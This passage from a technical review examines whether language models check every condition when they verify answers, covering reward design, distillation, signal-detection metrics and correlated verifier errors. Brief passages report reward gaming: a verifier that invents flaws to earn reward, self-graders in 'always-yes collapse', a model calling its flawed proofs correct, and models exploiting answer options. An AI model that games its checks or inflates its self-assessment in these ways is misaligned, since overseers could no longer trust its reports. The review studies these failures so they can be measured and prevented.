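Their alternative, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought are correct. If D of G attempts meet that standard, then

CoT-Pass@K = 1 − C(G − D, K) / C(G, K),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For example, if two of four attempts have the right answer but only one also has correct reasoning, Pass@2 is 83% and CoT-Pass@2 is 50%.

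Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, the same model after reinforcement learning on about 17,000 mathematics problems. The original model caught up in Pass@K on AIME 2024 and 2025 but remained clearly behind in CoT-Pass@K, even with 1,024 attempts. The difference was smaller on two sets of easier problems and absent on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

The researchers could not read all the chains, so they used a distilled reasoning model with 8 billion parameters to judge them. Such a judge may approve reasoning because the answer is right, which is the answer confirmation bias that Sun and colleagues describe. Reasoning models are also especially poor at noticing deleted steps, so the results are better evidence that training reduced wrong steps than that it reduced missing ones.

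Wen and colleagues also prove that outcome rewards favour correct reasoning under certain assumptions. The main one is that a correct chain of thought leads to the right answer with a higher probability, α, than a flawed one, β. The training method compares each attempt's reward with the average for its group. If a share p of the chains is correct, the average reward is pα + (1 − p)β, and the expected difference from it is

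- (1 − p)(α − β) for a correct chain
- −p(α − β) for a flawed chain.

The first difference is positive and the second is negative, so training makes correct chains more likely. But if the obvious condition alone decides the answer, a chain that skips the other conditions is as likely to reach the correct answer as one that checks them. Then α = β, both differences are zero, and the theorem gives no reason to expect the skipped checks to appear.

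The signal also disappears once a model always answers a question correctly, because every attempt then earns the same reward. When Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training, this happened for most of the training questions after about 400 steps. By then, the median share of right answers with correct reasoning was only about 70%, and the reward could no longer improve the reasoning behind the rest.

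These experiments support the claim that outcome rewards can improve reasoning. They do not test whether training teaches too little exhaustive checking when hidden conditions are rare, so that part of the explanation remains a conjecture. It could be tested directly by training copies of one model on tasks with different values of q and comparing how often each copy checks every condition.

### What models learn from copied traces

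Distillation could teach a model to write that it is checking its answer without teaching it which cases to check. Developers often keep only traces that end in the right answer, and a trace passes this filter even if the model skipped a condition and was right by luck. In the kept traces, a phrase such as "let me double-check" will often follow an answer that is already right, so a model trained on them could learn to write the phrase and then approve its answer.

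Kang and colleagues came closest to testing this. They took traces with correct answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B and cut them off at different points, so that some contained much more reflection. They then trained two ordinary models, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on these traces, keeping the total number of training tokens equal. With traces from Qwen3-8B, final accuracy was 4.05 percentage points higher after training on the most reflective set than on the least reflective one. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this difference and reflection for only 0.3, although the models wrote an average of 5,636 more tokens of reflection per response.

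The filter for right answers might explain why the models didn't learn to correct themselves, so Kang and colleagues also varied the share of traces in which the model had corrected a wrong answer. Raising this share from 0% to 100% made no clear difference. At every share tested, the models followed a wrong answer with a right one only about 4% to 6% of the time. They had learned to write more reflection without becoming better at correcting mistakes. The experiments did not test whether this reflection covered all the relevant conditions.

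The wording of reflection has some use, however. *OpenThoughts* (2025), which built a collection of reasoning traces for training, deleted phrases such as "wait" and "but wait" from the traces. Models trained on the edited traces scored 49.1% lower on average, relative to their earlier scores. The deletions may also have made the traces harder to follow, so we can't attribute the whole drop to the loss of checking.

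Copying can also transfer real improvements. Wen and colleagues trained the original Qwen2.5-32B on traces from its reinforcement-trained version, and the original model then nearly matched that version's accuracy on single attempts. Traces from later in the reinforcement training improved the model more, even when the judge had found errors in them.

Further training can remove the traces altogether. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (*Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, May 2026) trained four small reasoning models on chemistry questions whose answers included explanations but no separate reasoning traces. Two of the models, Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B, stopped producing valid traces on chemistry questions, but their accuracy rose to between 50% and 57%, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the loss.

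The damage extended to school mathematics too. With its default training format, Qwen3-8B still wrote a valid trace for 60% of the questions and answered 98% of those correctly. Its overall accuracy was 80%, so it must have answered only about 53% of the other questions correctly. Some of that difference could arise because the model lost its traces on harder questions.

Twist and colleagues preserved many of the traces by excluding the empty reasoning section from the training signal, so that the model was not rewarded for leaving it blank. Training on traces from GPT-5-mini worked even better for some models, but Olmo-3-7B then produced valid traces (complete and not empty, whatever their quality) for only 22% of the mathematics questions. The study shows that training can remove the reasoning in which a model would list its conditions, but it does not show how this affects exhaustive checks.

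Distillation can also teach verdicts directly. In *Mid-Harness* (2026), a model learned to imitate GPT-5.6 Sol's choices between possible actions for an agent working in a computer terminal. After training, it agreed with GPT-5.6 Sol more often but still had difficulty reasoning about commands. Even a student that copied its teacher perfectly would also copy its omissions.

### Training on compound conditions

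The most direct remedy would be to train a model on tasks where a less obvious condition decides the answer. Liu and colleagues did this with Qwen3-8B, and the model came to reject more claims without reasoning any better. They tried both supervised fine-tuning (training on example outputs) and reinforcement learning. They give no figures, so the size of the change is unclear.

The balance of the training examples could produce such a result. If most of the new claims are false, a model can earn more reward by rejecting more claims, without checking them any better. Pairing each false claim with the true claim it came from, and rewarding the model only when it judges both correctly, could prevent this. Zhang, Chen and Chen scored their satisfiability puzzles in a similar way.

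Junias and Pacheco had much more success with supervised fine-tuning on their compound answers. They used 11,996 training examples and got the following macro-F1 scores.

| Model | "and" | "or" | Mixed | "neither/nor" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before | 71.9 | 62.2 | 41.8 | 13.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, after | 93.6 | 94.4 | 91.5 | 89.5 |
| Flan-T5-base, after | 92.8 | 92.4 | 89.6 | 89.2 |
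| DeBERTa-v3-base, after | 87.6 | 87.2 | 82.4 | 84.8 |

Flan-T5 and DeBERTa are much smaller than Llama, and none of the three is a large reasoning model. Exactly one of the four options is right, so a model can't raise its score just by becoming stricter, as it can when it accepts or rejects claims one at a time.

Junias and Pacheco take these results as a sign that quirks of the dataset did not cause the earlier failures. Part of the improvement probably came from Llama learning a real but simple lesson. Before training, it seemed to look for the most plausible pair, and on "neither/nor" items it had to learn to look for the least plausible one.

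But that lesson can't explain a score of 89.5, because the "neither/nor" labels are so noisy that a solver with perfect judgment would score only about 74. To reach 89.5, Llama must have reproduced at least about 60% of the wrong labels, far more than the 25% expected from guessing. It had probably also learned to recognise which answers GPT-4o-mini had written as implausible. In support of this, accuracy was only 47% when a program applied the connective perfectly to the untrained Llama's own verdicts, so training must also have changed how the model judged single answers.

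The researchers did not test whether the trained models did better on other tasks. If the models trained on everyday questions also did well on LOGICAL-SATA, the researchers' second benchmark, that would be evidence of a more general skill. Even then, the models would only have shown that they can check two conditions, and they might still fail on a longer list.

*SCI-Verifier* (2025) reports that supervised fine-tuning alone made a base model fairly good at judging scientific answers, while reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model worked poorly. Reinforcement learning was competitive when it started from a model that could already reason.

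### Rewards for complete reasoning

A reward can also depend on the reasoning itself, so that a skipped step costs something even when the answer is right. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, did this for mathematical proofs. They report that models trained on final answers often approve proofs with obvious flaws. To train a better verifier, they had mathematicians score proofs on a scale that penalises omissions:

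- 1 for a complete and rigorous proof
- 0.5 for a sound proof with minor errors or omitted details
- 0 for a proof with fatal errors or critical gaps.

The verifier earned more reward the closer its score was to the mathematician's. It could therefore earn reward by scoring a flawed proof correctly while reporting flaws that did not exist. So Shao and colleagues trained a second model to check whether the reported flaws were real, and used its ratings in the verifier's reward. The average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the verifier's scores stayed the same.

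They then trained a model to write a proof followed by an assessment of it. For responses in the right format, the reward was

0.76 × (proof score) + 0.24 × (assessment score).

The assessment score depends on how closely the model's score for its own proof matches the verifier's and on whether the flaws the model reports are real. A model with a worthless proof gets nothing for calling it perfect, but up to 0.24 for explaining what is wrong. Without this training, the model tended to declare its proofs correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws.

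The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. The model selected and refined its proofs using up to 64 checks of each, and mathematicians graded the results. On problems it did not fully solve, it could usually identify the real faults in its own work.

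This is the best evidence that rewarding completeness can work. It doesn't show how much of the success came from the reward, because the main comparisons are with other systems rather than with the same model trained only on final answers. The reward also covers gaps in proofs, and a model that learns to find these gaps may still overlook a title in a long list.

For tasks with several requirements, a reward can cover each condition on a checklist. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) uses the model itself to grade its responses against such a list, so the model can earn more reward either by meeting more conditions or by grading itself more leniently. In what the paper calls "always-yes collapse", the model approves nearly every item whether or not the response satisfies it. Poor responses then earn high rewards, and training no longer favors better ones. Without a safeguard against this, training could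 make performance worse.

DeepSeekMath-V2 reduces this risk by using a separate verifier, which the researchers first trained on human scores. But if an independent grader's checklist leaves out a condition, a model can still earn the full reward without checking that condition.

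## Telling missing knowledge from failed reasoning

A model that wrongly approves a claim may have skipped a condition, or it may have checked the condition but got the facts wrong. Training it to check every condition won't help much in the second case. Comparing four versions of the same task can help tell the two cases apart. In each version, the facts come from either the model or a correct list, and either the model or a program combines them into a verdict.

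### Four versions of one task

Suppose again that a tenant wants a flat that has a lift, allows dogs and costs under €1,000. Two imaginary models judge flats that meet every requirement except the price limit.

- Model A judges any single condition correctly 90% of the time when asked about it alone, but ignores the price when it judges a whole flat.
- Model B always considers all three conditions. It judges the first two correctly 90% of the time, but the price only 60% of the time.

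If the errors are independent, the models wrongly accept these shares of the flats:

| Source of the facts | Who combines them | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model | model | 81% | 32% |
| Model | program | 8% | 32% |
| Correct list | model | 100% | 0% |
| Correct list | program | 0% | 0% |

Letting a program combine the facts removes almost all of Model A's errors but none of Model B's. Supplying correct facts removes Model B's errors but adds to Model A's, because some of Model A's correct rejections had depended on misjudging the lift or the dogs. The last row, where a program combines correct facts, checks the test itself. Any wrong verdict there means that either a label or the program's rule is wrong.

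Results from real models are harder to interpret. Asking about each condition separately also tells the model what the conditions are, so a gain attributed to the program may come from a list that the model would not have made itself. The question format can also differ between versions. Junias and Pacheco ran three of these versions on Llama-3.1-8B, but in the one where they supplied the single verdicts, they asked about one pair of answers at a time instead of offering four options.

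Supplying facts can also hint at how the problem is structured. Telling Model A only that a flat costs €1,200 would teach it nothing new, but would point to the condition it ignores. The context statements that Liu and colleagues added to scientific claims had this problem. If a model improves after being given facts, that is therefore weak evidence that it didn't know them.

### Supplying facts for science questions

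Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) supplied facts to smaller models on a large scale in *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*, which first appeared in August 2025. They had DeepSeek-R1 answer science questions, extract the facts from its own reasoning traces and rewrite each fact as a general statement. They then put these facts in random order before the question in the smaller models' prompts.

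The researchers tested the ordinary models Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and versions of both that they had distilled from R1's traces on mathematics and science. As a baseline, each model received facts extracted from its own trace. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Its own facts | R1's facts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.2 | 47.2 |
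| Qwen2.5-7B, distilled | 40.8 | 54.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1 | 43.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, distilled | 39.4 | 54.7 |

Giving the ordinary models R1's facts helped them more than distillation did. But when all the models had R1's facts, the distilled versions still scored 7 and 11 points higher than the ordinary ones, so facts were not the only thing the ordinary models lacked.

Li and colleagues point out that a model may not have known the facts, or may have known them but failed to recall them. Another experiment supports the second explanation for some facts. Distilling Qwen on mathematics alone also improved its science scores. On a quiz of facts from the distilled model's GPQA traces, the ordinary model got 72.3% right and the distilled one 73.0%, so the training apparently added little knowledge. Yet giving the ordinary model such facts raised its score on MMLU-Pro, another set of exam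 questions, from 59.0% to 63.7%.

The researchers conclude that learning to reason helps a model recall facts it already has. If so, a fact can be missing from an answer because the model's reasoning failed to retrieve it. However, the quiz was multiple-choice, so it shows only that the ordinary model could recognise the facts, which is easier than recalling them unprompted.

#### Facts that work as hints

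One GPQA question describes a therapy that makes cells skip a faulty section of a gene, and asks which of four structures is not involved: a lariat, antisense, R-loops or a polyA tail. R1's facts include statements that R-loops are not directly involved in this kind of gene processing and that adding a polyA tail is unrelated to skipping. A reader who knows no biology could use these statements to narrow the four options to two.

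Li and colleagues checked the facts from 300 traces by hand and found that none revealed the final answer. They also argue that if the extraction had leaked answers, giving a model its own facts would have changed its score. But any leaked answer would be the one the model had already given, so returning it should make little difference. In the published example, the facts from Qwen's own trace include the explicit statement that the therapy "does not involve R-loops".

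In a further test, the researchers mixed R1's facts with facts from five other questions in the same subject. On MMLU-Pro, ordinary Qwen then gained 5.9 points instead of 9.8, and the version of Llama distilled on mathematics gained 3.6 instead of 9.4. The researchers take the remaining gains as evidence that the facts supply general knowledge rather than hints, but any hints in the original facts were still in the prompt, though harder to find.

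#### Labels for the cause of failure

The researchers also examined the causes of individual failures, using 1,260 questions that o3-mini or o4-mini had answered wrongly at low reasoning effort and correctly at high effort. GPT-4.1 compared the two answers to each question and classified the cause of the error as poor reasoning, missing knowledge, both or unclear. It attributed the error to poor reasoning in 91% of cases, and the researchers did so in 90% of the 80 cases they judged themselves.

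These similar totals don't show that the labels are reliable. Two judges who each chose "reasoning" at random about 90% of the time would agree on about 83% of the cases. The paper's appendix calls the similar totals "agreement" but doesn't report how often GPT-4.1 and the researchers gave a question the same label.

The choice of questions also favours "reasoning" as the explanation for the model's failures at low effort, because the model had answered each question correctly when it reasoned for longer. But if longer reasoning helps a model recall facts, as the study's other results suggest, the model may have failed some questions because it didn't recall the facts.

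### Execution and knowledge bottlenecks

In *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (September 2026), Lee, Kang and colleagues tested newer models by intervening partway through their reasoning. They distinguish two situations. In an execution bottleneck, a model can reach the right answer by its own reasoning but doesn't do so reliably. In a knowledge bottleneck, more reasoning is not enough, because the model can't reliably find, reconstruct or use the information it needs.

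To decide which situation a model is in, the researchers stop a reasoning trace at some point s and let the model continue from there N times. The value of that point is the share of continuations that end in the correct answer:

V(s) = (number of correct continuations) / N

They used N = 8. They counted the point as an execution bottleneck if at least one continuation was correct, and as a knowledge bottleneck if none was.

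The researchers tested reasoning models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 4 families, with up to 14 billion parameters, on competition mathematics and on GPQA questions without the answer options. They interrupted incorrect traces and inserted either a prompt to reflect, such as "Wait, let me double-check", a hint about the problem, or a hint about an unrelated problem. At knowledge bottlenecks, the unrelated hints did little, the prompts to reflect helped modestly, and the relevant hints helped much more. Larger models generally made better use of the hints. Knowledge bottlenecks were more common in science than in mathematics, as one would expect if facts matter more in science.

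#### Why zero successes don't prove ignorance

If a model has a 5% chance of success from some point, all eight continuations will fail about 66% of the time (0.95⁸). At the 95% confidence level, eight failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate as high as 31%, and 64 failures in a row with a rate as high as about 4.6%.

Lee and colleagues examined this problem with Qwen3-4B. At 76 points, none of the model's first eight continuations succeeded, but at 28 of these, at least one succeeded within 64. Relevant hints still helped much more than reflection at these 28 points, which suggests that the distinction is useful even though the label is unreliable. They describe it as a practical distinction about what a model can reach with limited effort, not about whether the model lacks the information.

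The experiment also used only problems that the model had solved in 25% to 75% of 16 attempts. A model that sometimes solves a problem from the start must be able to find what it needs, so a hopeless point in one of its traces may come from an earlier reasoning mistake rather than missing knowledge.

This criterion has a more serious problem with exhaustive checks. A model that knows every fact but always skips the same condition will fail in every continuation, so the criterion wrongly classifies it as having a knowledge bottleneck.

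The hints don't show whether a model lacked knowledge or failed to reason, either. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved each problem, then wrote a hint that did not reveal the answer. For science questions, the hint mainly supplied missing knowledge, but for mathematics it described the key strategy or the direction of the derivation. A mathematical hint such as "treat zero separately" would help a model that had divided by n fix its mistake, but would not give it any fact it didn't know.

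Lee and colleagues also trained a model to request facts, which gives away less. The model, a version of Qwen3-4B, could send short questions to stronger models. These did not see the problem and were told to reply only with relevant concepts, theorems, formulas or facts. On 1,158 hard problems, the share it solved at least once in eight attempts rose from 21.2% to 46.0%. When the trained model chose to ask, the reply raised the chance of success by 5.3 percentage points on average, while further thinking brought essentially no gain. The model had to work out what it was missing, though a reply that names the right theorem can still suggest a strategy.

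### Strictness as a third factor

Stricter prompts made Gemini-3.0-Flash reject more claims without improving its ability to tell good claims from bad ones. Signal detection theory measures strictness and this ability separately. Let H be the share of good claims that a judge accepts and F the share of bad claims it accepts. The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations, so that z(50%) = 0, z(84%) ≈ 1 and z(16%) ≈ −1. Then

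- d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2.

A higher d′ means the judge is better at separating good claims from bad ones, and guessing gives a d′ of 0. A positive c means the judge leans towards rejecting claims, and a negative c means it leans towards accepting them.

When Liu and colleagues tested models on clinical-trial claims, Gemini-3.0-Flash accepted 86.1% of the true claims and 26.1% of the compositional false ones, which fail only on a less obvious condition. Its d′ is therefore 1.085 + 0.640 ≈ 1.73. The paper reports acceptance rates but not d′ or c. The table gives both for five of the models tested.

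| Model | d′, ordinary false claims | d′, compositional false claims | c, compositional false claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.41 | 2.06 | +0.18 |
| o4-mini | 2.43 | 1.82 | −0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.08 | 1.79 | +0.20 |
| Gemini-3.0-Flash | 2.19 | 1.73 | −0.22 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.60 | 1.19 | +0.03 |

Gemini-3.0-Flash wrongly accepted 26.1% of compositional false claims and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 13.8%, almost entirely because Gemini was less strict. Their d′ values are nearly equal, so they were about equally good at telling true claims from false ones, but their c values have opposite signs. GPT-4o-mini was worse at telling these claims apart. With about 200 claims of each kind, each d′ has a margin of error of about 0.3, so the smaller differences in the table mean little.

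Every model has a lower d′ on the compositional false claims. The drop is 0.47 for Gemini-3.0-Flash and 0.29 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, though Claude's is small enough that it could be chance. However, both comparisons use the same ordinary true claims, so H is identical in the two columns and cancels out of the difference. The drop in d′ is therefore just the rise in false acceptances on another scale. We can't tell from it whether the models judge compositional claims less well or just accept anything written in that style more readily.

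Testing the models on true claims in the same compositional style would show whether leniency explains the drop. Gemini-3.0-Flash's drop would disappear if it accepted about 94% of these claims instead of 86%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's would disappear if it accepted about 84% instead of 76%. The average acceptance rates that Liu and colleagues report for such claims suggest that leniency explains at least part of the drop.

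These calculations assume that a judge's impressions of good and bad claims follow normal curves with the same spread. Using d′ removes the effect of strictness from the comparison, but a low d′ can result from missing facts, skipped conditions or mistakes in combining information. It therefore can't replace the four versions of the task.

### What the answer options give away

The R1 facts about R-loops and polyA tails were such strong hints partly because the question listed both as options. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, measured how much models gain from listed options in general. They gave 27 models, including o3, questions from 15 benchmarks with and without the options. If k is the number of options, A_MC the accuracy with options and A_FT the accuracy without them, then their measure of exploitation is

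E = (A_MC − 1/k) − A_FT × (k − 1)/k.

E is a model's accuracy with answer options minus the accuracy it would get by answering every question it can solve without them and guessing on the rest. Suppose a model gets 60% right without options and 85% with four. Guessing on the remaining 40% would bring it to 70%, so E is 15 percentage points.

Large reasoning models often did significantly better when they could reason about the options than when they had to answer freely. Multiple-choice scores were still a good indicator of how well models answered freely if the models did all their reasoning before they saw the options. According to a 2026 summary of *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters*, harder wrong options don't reliably solve the problem, and the wrong option a model picks is often a misleading sign of its actual mistake, so it is risky to infer from the choice alone that the model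 skipped a condition.

In another variant, which resembles an exhaustive check, Raman and colleagues sometimes replaced the right answer with "No other option is correct". A careful model should choose this only after ruling out all the others. A 70-billion-parameter distillation of R1 chose it in only 58% of the cases where it was right, though it seldom chose it wrongly. The model may have failed in some of these cases because it couldn't solve the question.

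Models that use the answer options can be drawing on knowledge and reasoning, though they sometimes rely on shallow cues. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 models the options without the question. GPT-5 still got 55.7% right on ARC, a set of school science questions. The researchers read 180 reasoning traces from three other models and found some shallow cues, such as picking the "messiest" number, but more often the models recalled facts, eliminated false statements or guessed what the question was. On ARC, the guessed question matched the real one 83% of the time when the model answered correctly, compared with 9% when it answered wrongly.

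Eliminating options can therefore take knowledge and reasoning. But listed options still make completeness easier to achieve, because the test's author has already found all the candidates.

### A test that controls for all of these

A better test would need only simple geography. The claim "Ireland uses the euro, drives on the left and has a land border with the United Kingdom" is true, and replacing "the United Kingdom" with "France" makes it false. A program with a table of facts could generate thousands of such pairs and label each claim without any dispute about its meaning.

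1. Every false claim has a true twin that differs in one condition and has the same length and style. Some pairs differ in the obvious condition and others in a less obvious one. The same facts take both roles across the test, so neither role has harder facts.
2. The model answers a separate question about each fact, several times and without options. A program combines these answers into verdicts. Simply keeping the facts that the model always gets right would not be enough, because ten correct answers out of ten still allow an error rate of up to 26%.
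3. In the versions with supplied facts, the model receives a full fact sheet on the country, in random order and with many irrelevant entries, so that the selection doesn't point to the false condition.
4. The model judges one claim per conversation and names any condition that fails. This removes the help from listed options and exposes correct rejections with wrong reasons.
5. The researchers calculate d′ and c separately for the obvious and the less obvious pairs, using each group's own true claims.

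If the model had a completeness-verification gap, its d′ would be lower on the less obvious pairs when it combined the facts itself, but not when the program combined the model's answers. If the difference remained even with the fact sheet in the prompt, missing knowledge could not explain it. If only c changed, the model would just have become more lenient. The test would need about 800 pairs of each kind to bring the margin of error on each d′ down to about 0.15. With 200, the margin would be 0.3, as large as Claude Sonnet 4.5's whole drop on the clinical-trial claims.

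## What a gap would mean for reliability

Even rare omissions add up when there are many conditions. If a document must meet 50 conditions and meets each one 99% of the time, independently, it will meet all of them only about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605). Meeting all 50 in 99% of documents would require an error rate of about 1 in 5,000 per condition. If errors cluster in a few documents, more than 60% of documents will meet every condition, and the 99% target will allow a higher error rate.

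The harm from a lenient check also depends on how many bad items reach it. Let b be the share of claims that are bad, H the share of good claims that the checker accepts, and F the share of bad claims it accepts. The bad share of the accepted claims is then

bF / (bF + (1 − b)H).

Gemini-3.0-Flash accepted 86.1% of the true claims about clinical trials, 13.4% of the ordinary false ones and 26.1% of the false ones that fail only on a less obvious condition. If 10% of the claims it checks are false, about 1.7% of the claims it accepts will be false when the false claims are all ordinary, and about 3.3% when they all fail only on a less obvious condition. If half of the claims are false, those shares rise to about 13% and 23%.

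### When another check helps

If three checks each miss a flaw 40% of the time and their errors are independent, all three will miss it 6.4% of the time (0.4³). If they always miss it together, the rate stays at 40%.

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) models the cases between these extremes. Each flaw has its own chance, α, of getting past a check, and the chance that k checks all miss a flaw is the average of αᵏ over all flaws. The flaws that survive the first check are mostly the hard ones, so later checks catch a smaller share of the rest. The table applies this formula to checks that miss 40% of flaws on average.

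| How the misses are related | 1 check | 3 checks | 10 checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 40% | 6.4% | 0.01% |
| Correlation of 0.25 | 40% | 14% | 2.6% |
| A fifth of flaws always escape, the rest escape 25% of the time | 40% | 21% | 20% |
| Same blind spot | 40% | 40% | 40% |

The second row assumes that α follows a beta distribution with parameters 1.2 and 1.8. The chance that three checks all miss a flaw is then (1.2/3) × (2.2/4) × (3.2/5) ≈ 14%.

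Requiring every check to approve also loses good items. Three independent checks that each accept 86.1% of good claims would all accept only 64% of them. In one of Han's examples, a check accepts right answers more than twice as often as wrong ones on average. Yet after enough checks, most of the surviving answers are wrong, because some wrong answers pass nearly every time and hardly any right ones do.

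### How similar models' errors are

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2.

All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item. Even when all the models agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. The "right" answers were the majority opinions of 100 people, who often disagreed, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings.

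Choosing a checker from another model family may help less than one would expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula for the share of false claims that two checkers both accept. If they accept shares p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

A test of 15 open models used linear probes to read verdicts from the models' activations. The correlation between probes was 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them, but the share of false claims that both probes accepted was only slightly lower across families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8% within them. With another type of probe, the share was higher across families, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%. The accuracy of each checker matters about as much as the correlation. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found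 that more accurate models agree more often when both are wrong.

Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. The test is to ask both models about a statement and its opposite, for example that 61 is below 72 and that 61 is above 72. If both models accept both statements, they share an error. But if both accept only the false one, their answers are consistent and the test misses the error.

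Repeated checks help more in some subjects than in others. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), each check was a call to one of eight judge models, chosen at random. On MATH-500, replacing one call with a majority vote of nine raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%, because a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges. The share of right answers accepted also rose, from 93.1% to 95.5%, so the extra calls brought almost no net benefit. On GPQA, the extra calls reduced the share of wrong answers accepted by a quarter and helped the system choose right answers more often.

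Voting can even discard a right answer that one of the models found. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%. The best single model scored 90.5%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) also links stronger dependence between models to judges that approve too much.

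These studies measure whether models give the same wrong answers, not whether they skip the same conditions. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) comes closer because the 150 errors planted in its code, tutorials and scripts include missing functions. Two reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of them with a review by GPT-5.4 raised this to 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain could have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. The evidence is also weak because Song couldn't verify the records of the same-model reviews.

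A second model can also question an answer instead of just voting on it. In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 defend its answers with three to five smaller claims, while Claude Haiku 4.5 challenged the weakest one. On GPQA Diamond, Haiku accepted 77% of the answers unchanged. Of these, 84.2% were right, about 30 percentage points more than among the rest. On the harder Humanity's Last Exam, acceptance no longer indicated a right answer for some weaker pairs of models. The checker's instructions were to accept an answer if the listed claims were specific, verifiable and consistent, so it could approve an answer whose list of claims left something out.

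### What testing proposed answers can't show

Yin argued in August 2026 that sampling, like substitution, can confirm proposed answers but can't show that none is missing. Yin sorts checks into six levels by where their standard comes from and what a pass guarantees.

| Level | Source of the standard | What a pass guarantees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L0 | The model's own statement | Nothing |
| L1 | Rules taken from the problem | The answer fits those rules |
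| L2 | Independent facts, such as known answers or measurements | The proposed answers are right |
| L3 | A formal method for one property | Nothing is missing for that property, within a declared domain |
| L4 | A proof system for a whole domain | Nothing is missing within that domain |
| L5 | A checker for every property | Impossible in general |

In one of Yin's examples, a model proposed only 2 when the right answers were 0 and 2. Substitution passed this answer, but a solver that computed the full set of solutions found that 0 was missing. In a test on 20 problems, a checker that sampled values passed three wrong answers, each time because the sample left out the value that would have exposed the error.

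Random sampling can show that exceptions are rare, but not that there are none. If 300 random cases contain no exception, we can be 95% confident that exceptions make up less than about 1% of all cases. But if only one of the 1,048,576 assignments of twenty yes/no variables is an exception, a random sample of 300 has about a 0.03% chance of including it. Testing every assignment would settle whether an exception exists.

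Solvers and proof checkers can cover infinitely many cases, but only for the problem they receive. If a model translates n² = 3n for a solver and adds the condition that n must be positive, the solver will correctly report that 3 is the only solution. The original equation also has the solution 0, but the solver can't detect that the translation excluded it.

The same problem can arise with Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. Yin points to Safe, a system in which Lean checks each step of a model's reasoning but the model writes the statement of that step. A model could prove one statement about positive n and another about negative n without mentioning zero. If a single theorem covers every n, Lean will reject the proof until it handles zero. Someone still has to check that the theorem expresses the original question.

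A theorem can also be true and still leave out part of what users want. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes how a general-purpose AI rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean and proved that it works. The theorem states that decompressing a compressed file restores the original for all data smaller than one gibibyte, which no test suite could show. A program that left every file unchanged could also satisfy the theorem, because it doesn't require the compressed file to be smaller.

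Yin's argument rests on what the different checks can prove, and the experiments add little to it. The experiments used one family of models. The full system solved only 13 to 16 of the 20 problems, while the model alone solved all 20. Most of the failures came from how the model divided the problems into parts.

### Translating instructions into constraints

A system called NSVIF shows how well a model can write its own checks. Su, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs*, built it to judge whether a text follows the instructions in a prompt. It works as follows:

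1. A model lists the constraints in the instructions and writes a logical formula that joins them with connectives such as "and", "or" and "not".
2. For constraints that a program can test, such as a word count, the model writes a program. For others, such as a positive tone, it writes a question for a language model.
3. The system runs these checks on the text.
4. Z3, a constraint solver, combines the results into a verdict.

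The researchers tested it on 820 texts, of which 429 broke at least one constraint. The table gives the error rates. Those for DeepSeek-R1 are calculated from the paper's precision and recall figures.

| Method | Bad texts accepted | Good texts rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1, judging directly | 81% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1, told to check each constraint in turn | 10% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1, separate judgments combined by Z3 | 19% | 13% |
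| GPT-4.1, full system | 5% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-R1, judging directly | 12% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-R1, full system | 4% | 25% |

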